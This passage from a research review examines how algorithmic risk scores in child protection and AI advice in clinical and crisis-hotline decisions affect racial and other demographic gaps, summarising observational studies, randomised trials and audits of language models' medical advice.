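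Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why staff departed from the score. Many complained that the tool relied on a family's history and ignored the allegation. One described a family whom the agency had just investigated and found to be coping well. When an anonymous caller repeated the complaint, the tool gave the family a high score again. In another case, a judge had referred a family whose child was already in custody. The family had used public mental-health services more than 50 times, and the caseworker correctly predicted a very high score, which was 20. The caseworker still wanted to close the report because an investigation would have served no purpose.

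Other workers discounted old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research team, quotes one as saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". One supervisor said that the smaller racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". If Black families have more old records, workers who discount those records will narrow the gap without thinking about race.

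Five caseworkers said they considered whether racial bias had affected what people reported, and one of them called many of the reports about Black families "bogus". Four other caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race. These explanations are plausible, but the workers may have been explaining a pattern they had only just heard about. The researchers had shown them figures on the racial gap before asking about it, and those figures came from decisions made at least three years earlier.

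### Racial gaps before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues cover a much longer period, from January 2010 to September 2019. Using 79,725 discretionary reports, they compared how investigation rates for Black and white families changed when the county adopted the tool. Before the change, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report with a Black child. The gap then fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same score and similar details, it fell from 6.4 to 3.3 points.

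The gap fell most, from 9.2 to 3.2 points, among reports with scores of 18 to 20, most of which triggered a default investigation. That reduction lasted. The overall gap dropped sharply in the year the county adopted the tool but later rebounded.

This method assumes that without the tool, the racial gap would have stayed the same. If the county had started training staff about racial bias in 2016, for example, the estimated effect of the tool would include the effect of the training. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no such change. The effect was also concentrated among reports with high scores, which supports their explanation, because training would probably have affected reports with lower scores too.

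Rittenhouse and colleagues could run a stronger test for removals because the county always investigates allegations of abuse, so the tool could not affect whether those families were investigated. Using those families as a comparison group, they estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, about half of the original gap. This estimate is less certain than the one for investigations and would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

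A smaller gap could still be bad for children if staff had stopped investigating families who needed help. To check this, the researchers counted reports that staff closed without an investigation but that ended in a child's removal from home within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those about Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, from 21.7% to 17.8% of all reports about white families and from 24.8% to 20.2% of all those about Black families. These declines suggest that staff were choosing better which cases to investigate in both groups. They are weaker evidence about how many children were in danger, because the decision to remove a child can also be wrong.

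Two of the researchers who did the study, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract with the county and still work with the county on other projects. Both also disclose interests in Social Data Analytics, a data consulting company. Their coauthor Rittenhouse discloses no such tie. The 2024 draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, states that nobody commissioned the analysis. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the tool would be more convincing.

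Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* says the racial gap among the highest-risk reports fell by 83%, compared with 65% in the published study. According to Cheng and colleagues, an earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy.

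### How the findings fit together

Fogliato et al. and Stapleton et al. both found that the tool alone would have produced the widest racial gap. Rittenhouse et al. did not estimate what the tool would have done alone. The three studies differ on whether staff did better with the tool than without it.

| Study | Period | Gap before the tool | Gap with the tool | Gap for the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
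| Fogliato and colleagues | 2015–2017 | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 2015–2018 | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 10.9 points | 7.6 points | not estimated |

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Two of the studies compare the period after the tool's launch with only the 19 months before it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues go back to 2010. They note that the gap just before the launch was smaller than the average for earlier years, so a study with a short baseline would tend to find a smaller fall. The studies also measure the gap differently. Stapleton and colleagues count children, so a report about four siblings counts four times, while the others count reports. Fogliato and colleagues compare reports that include a Black child with all other reports, not only those about white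 children.

Their finding of no significant effect also doesn't rule out a modest one. They estimate that after the launch, investigations of cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose less for Black families than for others. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as Rittenhouse and colleagues' result for high scores.

Advice from a tool with a wide racial gap can narrow the gap in staff decisions. Suppose the county receives 100 reports about Black families and 100 about white families, and 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white families have high scores. If the tool decided alone and selected only high scores, the gap would be 20 percentage points. Without the tool, staff investigate 30 of the 40 high-score Black families, 10 of the 20 high-score white families, and 30% of the low-score families in each group. This gives 48 investigations of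 Black families and 34 of white families, a gap of 14 points. If a default to investigate high-score families then raises the 30 to 32 and the 10 to 15, the gap falls to 11 points.

In this example the default narrows the gap by adding investigations of high-risk white families whom staff had overlooked, without sparing any Black family an investigation. Something similar may have happened in Allegheny County, where Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool mainly led staff to investigate more white families at high risk of removal. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether those investigations protected children. Stapleton disputed the county's claims in an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center and said of the tool, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families". The corrected data support this, since staff investigated about half of Black children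 both before and after the tool was introduced.

The racial gap may narrow even without the default. In a randomised trial elsewhere, *Better Together* (2025) found that a score with no default also reduced the gap, though mainly among low-risk children.

### Disability and the dispute over the tool's design

Critics of the tool object to the records it uses as well as to its racial effects. In January 2023, Ho and Burke reported for the Associated Press that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities (Fortune, 2023). They also described a wider concern that tools built on historical data will automate past inequalities.

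The concern about disability arises because the tool uses records from public services. A parent treated for depression or addiction by a public service has a record that the tool can use, while a parent with the same condition who pays privately or gets no treatment does not. If such records raise the score, the tool penalizes parents for seeking public help. The designers could defend using the records on the grounds that they help predict removal, but if investigators are quicker to remove children from disabled parents, a tool trained on removals will learn to predict that pattern.

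ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that a lawyer for one of the families, the Hackneys, filed a disability discrimination complaint with the Justice Department. She also filed or assisted with similar complaints for two other families, which involved mental illness and recovery from addiction. She says the department later opened a formal investigation, but the department declined to comment. It does not appear to have announced any outcome.

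Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reports that a county spokesman told the Associated Press he knew of no complaints to the department and would not discuss the wider criticisms. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, has defended the tool elsewhere. The National Criminal Justice Association quotes her argument that staff should not have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county also says that staff can override the tool and had no structured way to assess risk before 2016.

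These replies are stronger on race than on disability. The county can cite several studies that compare staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and none found that the racial gap widened. Those studies don't report how often staff investigated disabled parents. That would be hard to study with the county's own data, because those data probably identify many disabled parents only through their use of public services. A parent whose disability never led them to use those services would be counted as not disabled.

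## Randomised trials of risk scores in child protection

Some counties, though not Allegheny County, have tested a similar risk score by randomly choosing the cases in which staff saw it. Dane County used the same method for bail decisions.

### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a trial of a risk-scoring tool with 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped to build the Allegheny tool, also led the development of this one. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a risk below 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. It does not use race, ethnicity, disability or the allegation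 in the current call.

In this county, teams of about six social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. They read out the allegation, look up the family's records and discuss the case until they agree. They send an investigator to about 30% of families. During the trial, a team member also opened the tool, which showed scores for families in one group but not the other. Families that were reported again stayed in their original group. About 170 workers took part, whereas one judge made most of the decisions in Dane County.

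The tool made no recommendation and had no default, and nobody had to use it. Teams still wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where they could see it. The investigators who visited the homes did not normally see the score.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, combining several counts, such as urgent visits, injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into one index. This is a big improvement on counting new reports or removals, because child-protection staff don't decide which children go to hospital.

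### How far injuries fell

In their January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills reported that access to the score cut hospital visits for injuries by 29%, from 0.21 to 0.15 per child, among the 3,431 children who were reported to child protection in the trial's first year. They had not planned in advance to restrict the analysis to these children. They did so because children who entered later had only a few months of hospital records, and because teams could see everyone's score once the trial ended.

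A later version uses all 4,681 children and puts the fall at 21%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 44% to a rise of about 2%. This is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). The overall index of harm still fell significantly, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

Much of the improvement came from a small number of children with many hospital visits. The January 2025 draft estimates that the score kept about 20 children out of the worst 1% on the index. When the later version counts only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the fall in harm is smaller and no longer statistically significant. Children with many visits may matter most, since over half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment were in the worst 1%. But chance can more easily produce a result that depends on so few children.

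Two checks make it somewhat less likely that the fall in harm was due to chance or to a change in how families used hospitals. Less urgent hospital visits, which have little to do with maltreatment, did not fall. Harm also did not fall among families whose scores the team tried to open but could not, though this group was too small for a strong test.

### Why high scores did not lead to more investigations

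In Colorado, teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the risk score tool. The share did not rise for high-scoring children, although directing investigators to the families with the highest scores is the obvious way for such a tool to protect children.

In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported weak evidence that teams with the tool paid less attention to risk (p = 0.098). They later traced this to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool. The effect disappeared when they removed those children from the analysis.

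This is partly because a high score is often a poor reason to investigate. A family with a long record will have a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Conversely, state law requires the agency to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record and the child's score is low.

Teams that saw the score still seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. In the January 2025 draft, investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, though this difference was only marginally significant.

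Grimon and Mills argue that the score changed what the teams thought about. A team that already has a summary of the family's history can spend less effort piecing it together and more on what the caller said, who has custody and how the other children are doing. If so, the tool would improve decisions even if nobody followed the score.

They tested this account by searching the teams' notes for certain words. The share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time rose from 65% to 69%. Both changes are small, and the second is hard to interpret because the words about time include "past", "prior" and "history" as well as "new", "current" and "immediate". The rise could mean more attention to the old records or to the present allegation. The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the teams chose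 better.

If the account is right, a rule that forced teams to follow high scores would add little. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 when it had (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams that saw the score had apparently already found most of the endangered children whom a default like Allegheny's would catch.

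### Low-scoring Black children

The largest change in the trial was in how teams treated Black children with low scores (those below the median). The table gives approximate investigation rates, calculated from the regression results in the later version of *Better Together*.

| Share investigated | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Black children, low score | 69% | 32% |
| Other children, low score | 27% | 30% |
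| Gap | 43 points | 2 points |
| Black children, high score | 43% | 41% |
| Other children, high score | 31% | 30% |
| Gap | 11 points | 11 points |

Grimon and Mills explain this with a model of how people judge risk from uncertain evidence:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × evidence about this child

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the evidence. When the evidence is poor, a worker relies more on what they believe about the group. Suppose a team believes the average risk is 40 for Black children and 20 for others, and the evidence about one child from each group points to a risk of 10 for both. If γ is 0.5, the team estimates 25 for the Black child and 15 for the other. If the score raises γ to 0.8, the estimates are 16 and 12, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 4 even though the team's beliefs about the groups have not changed.

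The researchers think the fall in Colorado is too large for this mechanism alone to explain. They think a low score may also have led workers to think of "low-risk children" instead of "Black children". After talking to workers, they suggest that a low score gave teams the confidence not to investigate. The county had also trained its staff in cultural competency, so the same score might have less effect elsewhere.

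These results are based on only 170 Black children, and some comparison groups included as few as 23 of them. Siblings get the same decision, so there were fewer separate decisions than children. The next table shows how much the result depends on the method, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Method | Change in the racial gap | 95% confidence interval |
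|---|---|---|
| Low scores, main analysis | −40 points | −75 to −5 |
| Low scores, leaving out children of unknown race | −42 points | −78 to −7 |
| Low scores, adding race from hospital records | −22 points | −54 to +10 |
| Bottom of the scale, using the full 1–20 score | −23 points | −62 to +16 |
| All scores together | −13 points | −34 to +8 |

The fourth row gives the result of the analysis that Grimon and Mills registered before the trial, which is not statistically significant. The fifth row shows the effect on Black children as a whole. The best estimate is that the score cut the gap from 20 points to 7, but the data are also consistent with a somewhat wider gap.

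Another reason for caution is that, in the first table, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than high-scoring ones. Bias against Black children would not by itself produce that pattern. The low-scoring children may have had more serious allegations, or the 69% may be unusually high by chance, in which case some of the fall would have appeared without the tool.

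Fewer investigations are an improvement only if the children are safe. Low-scoring Black children came to about as much harm with the tool as without it, but the trial was too small to rule out an increase. The harm index fell more for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls than for other children, but none of these four differences is statistically significant on its own. The extra fall for Black children was 0.23 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.75. If real, the four differences would mean that the score helped worse-off groups most.

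The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. As in Allegheny, relying on the tool alone would have produced wider gaps than staff did with its help. The county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the tool, and the researchers found no sign that this would have made those children safer. Some of these estimates are also imprecise, but they require only the scores and the number of investigations, so they don't depend on guesses about what happened to anyone.

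### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of team meetings, which give more detail than meeting notes about how people used a score. The meetings took place in Douglas County, Colorado, which ran its own trial of a similar tool. The county filmed 52 meetings soon after introducing the tool, and 41 of the recordings were usable. They cover 207 reports of maltreatment, and the teams could see a score for a random subset of these reports.

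The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in between. This was reasonable, because middling scores were not very informative. Every score below 9 corresponded to a risk of removal under 5%, while a score of 20 corresponded to a risk of 35%.

When a score conflicted with their own view, the caseworkers said that the tool gave too much weight to old records and particular risk factors, and that it lacked the context of the case. Staff in Allegheny County made the same complaints. Eiermann and colleagues found that the caseworkers accepted the idea of scoring families, even though they discounted individual scores.

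The researchers saw only two cases in which caseworkers changed a decision in response to a high score. They think this helps explain why the wider trial in Douglas County found only modest effects. It also fits the finding from the larger Colorado trial that high scores did not lead to more investigations. But it makes a 21% fall in injuries harder to explain, because a tool that rarely changes decisions should not have much effect on how many children get hurt.

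One possible explanation is that the transcripts reveal only the cases where people openly changed their minds. Suppose a team is inclined to close a case but might investigate to be safe. A score of 2 could reassure the team enough to close it, and the transcript would show no change of mind. That would fit the result for low-scoring Black children. The transcripts don't show the score directing attention to new information, which is the other half of Grimon and Mills's account. The caseworkers also knew that the county was filming them, and they had only just started using the tool.

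A study without randomisation also suggests that low scores have the most influence. In a large county in the western United States, a technical fault meant that teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this fault to study about 130,000 decisions about individual people named in reports. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk cases and more often chose the less intrusive kind of investigation, but they did not treat higher-risk cases differently. The effects were modest and faded over time, so a trial that covers only the first months of a tool's use may overstate its lasting influence. The finding of small, fading effects is notable because Vaithianathan develops such tools.

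### Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the usual case record. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

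The two trials therefore led to similar conclusions about children's safety, even though the tools changed decisions in different ways. The changes may have differed because each tool supported a different decision. A Colorado team had to decide whether a particular call justified an investigation, and the law limited its choice. A supervisor deciding how closely to look at a case may have more freedom to act on a family's history.

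The fall in later reports is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries would be. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom neighbours and teachers might report, so more placements could reduce reports even if some placements were unnecessary. New reports can also be a poor sign of danger. Allegheny County's human services department stopped predicting new reports because a high score did not necessarily point to serious abuse or neglect, according to its *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

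Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. This finding is more reassuring if the trial included many Black children and could have detected a small change. The Colorado trial had almost as many children in total, but so few were Black that its confidence interval for the overall racial gap in investigations was 42 points wide.

### The existing gap as the starting point

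Both trials compare staff who have a score with staff who don't, so they measure a change from existing practice. Even if the racial gap did not widen, the original gap may have been unfair. In Colorado, teams without the tool investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children with the same score. Some of that gap may have been due to bias and some to differences in the allegations, which the score leaves out. Randomising access to the score can't separate the two, because both groups of teams started with the same habits and heard the same kinds of calls.

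The choice of outcome also affects what counts as an improvement. Hospital records depend less on the agency than removals do, but they miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit, and families with poor access to care may make fewer visits for the same injuries. They also omit the distress caused by unnecessary investigations. If the fall in investigations of low-scoring Black children was real, much of the benefit would have gone to families who never learned they had been reported, and hospital records would not show it.

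## Clinicians given biased or unbiased advice

In the Colorado trial, child-protection teams that were not shown a risk score already investigated Black children more often than other children with the same score. By contrast, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants showed no racial bias when they decided alone. Some of them then received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

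### Medical help or the police

The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency, and the participant chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. A wrong choice can be dangerous either way, since a violent patient may hurt a medical crew and the police may hurt a patient who was no threat.

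The researchers randomly described each man as Caucasian or African-American, and as either Muslim or of no stated religion. Different participants therefore read the same story with only the man's race or religion changed, so a consistent difference in their decisions must have come from those attributes.

About a fifth of the participants decided alone, and the rest saw advice from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Adam and colleagues made a biased version by training it further on only 2,000 short sentences. This version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, while an unbiased version suggested it equally often for every group. Participants saw only the model's advice, so GPT-2's age matters little here.

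Some participants received the advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others received a message that the model had "flagged this call for risk of violence". This message appeared whenever the model would have recommended the police, and nothing appeared when it would have recommended medical help.

The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that participants called the police. A value of 1 means it made no difference.

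| Odds ratio for calling the police | No advice | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American man | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

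Only the four values for biased recommendations are statistically significant. If clinicians called the police for 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they did so for about 51% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical experience gave little protection against the biased recommendations, which shifted clinicians' decisions about African-American men as much as non-experts'.

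The unaided decisions may have been fairer than they would be on a real hotline. Adam and colleagues point out that their summaries stated each man's race, and that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out biases that a label did not. The 95% confidence interval for unaided clinicians and African-American men was 0.60 to 1.17, so a small bias is possible even in this experiment.

### Flags had less influence

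Finding a significant effect for recommendations but not for flags doesn't prove that the two effects differ. A rough direct comparison, calculated from the published confidence intervals, gives good evidence of a difference for Muslim men (p is about 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts). The evidence is weaker for African-American men (about 0.25 and 0.07), although the difference is in the same direction in both groups.

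Wording had a clearer effect on how closely people followed the advice. The next table shows how much the odds of calling the police rose when the advice favoured calling them.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

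Clinicians followed biased recommendations as readily as unbiased ones, so they apparently didn't notice the bias. The flags did less harm largely because people paid less attention to them. That helps if the model is biased, but it also means people make less use of a good model's advice. For example, even unbiased flags did not significantly affect non-experts' decisions.

Clinicians did somewhat better, because they followed unbiased flags to some extent and ignored biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians stopped finding its flags reasonable. If so, the clinicians noticed that the model raised too many alarms, but may not have noticed that it raised them about particular groups. They might have been more likely to follow a biased model that flagged fewer calls overall. The difference between clinicians' responses to the two kinds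 of flag is only borderline significant by the same rough method.

### The step from a fact to an action

Participants knew to call the police only for a man who might be violent, so a flag for violence and a recommendation to call the police contained nearly the same information. But a person who sees a flag still has to decide whether the man sounds violent and whether the danger justifies sending police. Someone in a hurry can accept a recommendation without deciding either.

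Albright attributed a similar effect among Kentucky's judges to recommendations shielding them from blame. That can't be the main reason here, because nobody could blame a participant for a decision about an invented caller. More likely, participants wanted to save effort or felt that the model had been set up to give the right answer.

Some of the difference may be due to when advice appeared rather than how it was worded. When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation version named that action, while the flag version showed nothing. The recommendations therefore pushed participants in both directions, and the flags in only one. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a message such as "no risk of violence found" to the flag version.

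### Does a recommendation lower the standard of evidence?

People who receive recommendations may act on weaker evidence if the recommendations save them a step. Benk and Miller (2026) tested this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence they want before saying yes.

For the hotline, let H be the share of violent men for whom someone calls the police (the hit rate), and F the share of harmless men for whom they do (the false positive rate). *Sensitivity*, written d′, and the *threshold*, c, are then

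d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z converts a share into a position on a normal bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(90%) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling violent men from harmless ones. A higher c means the person needs more evidence before calling the police.

Suppose one clinician calls the police for 66% of violent men and 10% of harmless ones, while another calls them for 90% and 34%. Both have a sensitivity of 1.69. If half the men are violent, both are right 78% of the time, so a hospital that measured only accuracy would see no difference between them. But the first has a threshold of 0.43 and the second of −0.43, so the second calls the police for more than three times as many harmless men.

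Benk and Miller gave 290 lay people in Britain word puzzles instead of medical cases. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Most groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The *hypothesis-driven* group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation.

| Help from the AI | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
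|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three kinds of recommendation lowered people's threshold for saying yes, but accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations seem to have made people even readier to say yes, which is consistent with the loan experiment in which charts of a model's reasoning made decisions less fair. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. This fits what Adam and colleagues found for clinicians, although the experts in the puzzle study were lay people with relevant knowledge.

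These results support the idea that a recommendation changes the standard of evidence, but they are weaker evidence about flags, because a flag for violence suggests an answer and the hypothesis-driven tool did not. The threshold in the hypothesis-driven group was also only 0.10 higher than in the group given a plain recommendation, and with standard errors of about 0.06, that gap could be due to chance. The clearest difference was between the hypothesis-driven group and the group given recommendations with an explanation.

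A lower threshold can also correct some mistakes. People without AI had a very high threshold of 1.16, so they missed many real themes, some of which they would have found with a lower one. A lower threshold doesn't create a disparity if it falls equally for everyone. A racial gap arises if people demand less evidence whenever the model recommends police and the model does so more often for one race. Benk and Miller's puzzles involved no groups of people, so their study did not test whether a lower threshold leads to a racial gap.

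Leaving out the recommendation slowed people down. The hypothesis-driven group took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group given a plain recommendation. Someone answering calls to a crisis hotline may not have the extra time.

### The same advice for two patients

Even unbiased advice can widen a gap if doctors use it more readily for some patients. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, with 50 American physicians recruited through Stanford University's email lists. Each physician watched an actor describe the same episode of possible heart trouble. The patient was a white man for 25 physicians and a Black woman for the other 25.

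The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about how to respond and could revise each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For the first two questions, everyone read the same answers, which the researchers had prepared. For the last two, physicians could ask the model anything.

| Average share of correct answers | Before GPT-4 | After GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
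| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

The gains were almost identical (p = 0.88 for the difference). Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias.

The trial is too small to support that conclusion firmly. If physicians' gains had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 questions, which is plausible for a four-question test, the margin of error for the difference between the two patients would be about 10 to 12 percentage points. That rules out the advice having helped only one of the patients, but it could still have helped one nearly twice as much as the other. For comparison, the biased recommendations in the hotline experiment would produce a racial gap of about 11 points in the example above.

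Physicians did better with the Black woman both before and after the advice. Goh and colleagues had not expected this, because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. They suggest that physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them over a video call. Since the patients differed in both race and sex, the trial can't show which mattered.

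Good advice could have helped most of the physicians, because only 12% at first chose the correct response to the patient's symptoms, a full dose of aspirin and a trip to the emergency department. Another 62% would have arranged a stress test within two or three days. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test too when the researchers repeated their prompts. A later trial with the same questions might therefore have found that ChatGPT's advice supported the physicians' most common mistake.

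The prepared answers also gave the same advice for both patients, and the researchers checked that the model's suggestions did not vary with the patient's stated race or sex. The trial therefore tested whether doctors used the same advice equally for both patients. It did not test how they would respond to biased advice from a language model.

### How much language models' advice varies

Many tests for bias in language models' medical advice don't involve a doctor. Researchers give a model the same case repeatedly and change only the description of the patient. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models this way on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared in a neutral version and with each of 23 labels, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income".

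The labels changed some kinds of advice much more than others. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental-health assessment for unhoused patients than for patients without a label. But the labels that significantly raised the chance of an "urgent" rating raised it by less than 2 percentage points, averaged across the models. Models recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that a larger version of the study, with 1,000 cases and 1.7 million answers, found similar patterns.

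Some of these differences may be fair. Housing can matter to a treatment decision, for example, because a patient with nowhere to recover may have a good reason to stay in hospital. It is harder to think of a medical reason for giving richer patients more scans. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

Newer results for pain treatment are more reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It indicated race and sex either with a label or only with a name, in case an explicit label made models more careful. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Earlier researchers had found significant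 differences on one of the same sets of cases, but they tested GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Ratings of pain hardly varied with the patient, but the first part of the study, which covered four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients got opioids. The choice of model mattered far more. The same white male patient received the higher dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another. A hospital could therefore change many patients' treatment by switching models, even if neither model was biased.

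Researchers can also mistake randomness for bias. Young and Matthews cite audits in which changing a patient's gender altered between 10% and 44% of models' triage answers. But they also cite a study in which a clinical AI chose different actions in about 9% of pairs of identical prompts, and in about 18% for decisions about controlled drugs, a category that includes opioids. Researchers who count changed answers have to subtract these random changes before attributing the rest to the patient's gender. Omar and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing average answers, in which random changes tend to cancel out.

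Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students and concluded that the patient's gender affected the models more. This is hard to judge because they measured consistency with mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer to one version of a case helps predict the answer to another. A model that recommends tests for everyone scores zero, even though gender never changes its answer. The models almost always recommended tests and almost never recommended care at home, so they would have scored low even without any bias.

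A sensitive attribute can also influence a model through the way doctors write about patients. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatising language in medical notes, such as wording that doubts or blames the patient, affected models' treatment decisions far more than stated characteristics such as race, age and gender. If doctors write this way more often about some groups, the language becomes a proxy for the attribute. A test that changes only the patient's race in the note would miss this effect.

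None of these studies shows that doctors would be fairer than the models. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* found bias in 26% to 33% of GPT-4o's responses to cases designed to provoke it, but warns against assuming that clinicians would do much better. It cites an experiment in which physicians with more implicit racial bias prescribed opioids less often to Black patients with cancer pain and more often to white patients with cancer pain.

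### From the model's advice to the clinician's decision

A biased model affects patients only if clinicians act on its advice. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* concludes that safety training hides models' biases without removing them, and that clinicians must therefore be the "ultimate safeguard". The clinicians in the hotline experiment did not guard well against bias when they received recommendations.

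Clinicians also miss errors in advice from more recent models. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. For some of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into GPT-4o's suggestions. These physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an earlier experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, in which explanations did not protect them from biased models. One of these models predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over (Medical Xpress, 2023).

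Clinicians may use an AI's advice better if they form their own opinion first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians judging skin conditions deferred more to an AI if they saw its answer before making their own judgment. Green and Chen's online participants did best when they first recorded their own estimate of a defendant's risk.

A model can influence doctors without recommending anything. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, medical students saw no advice from a model, but those who read cases that GPT-4 had summarised or turned into a conversation recommended fewer tests and more care at home than those who read the original cases. If a model left out more about some groups of patients, readers would have no recommendation to question and might not know that anything was missing.

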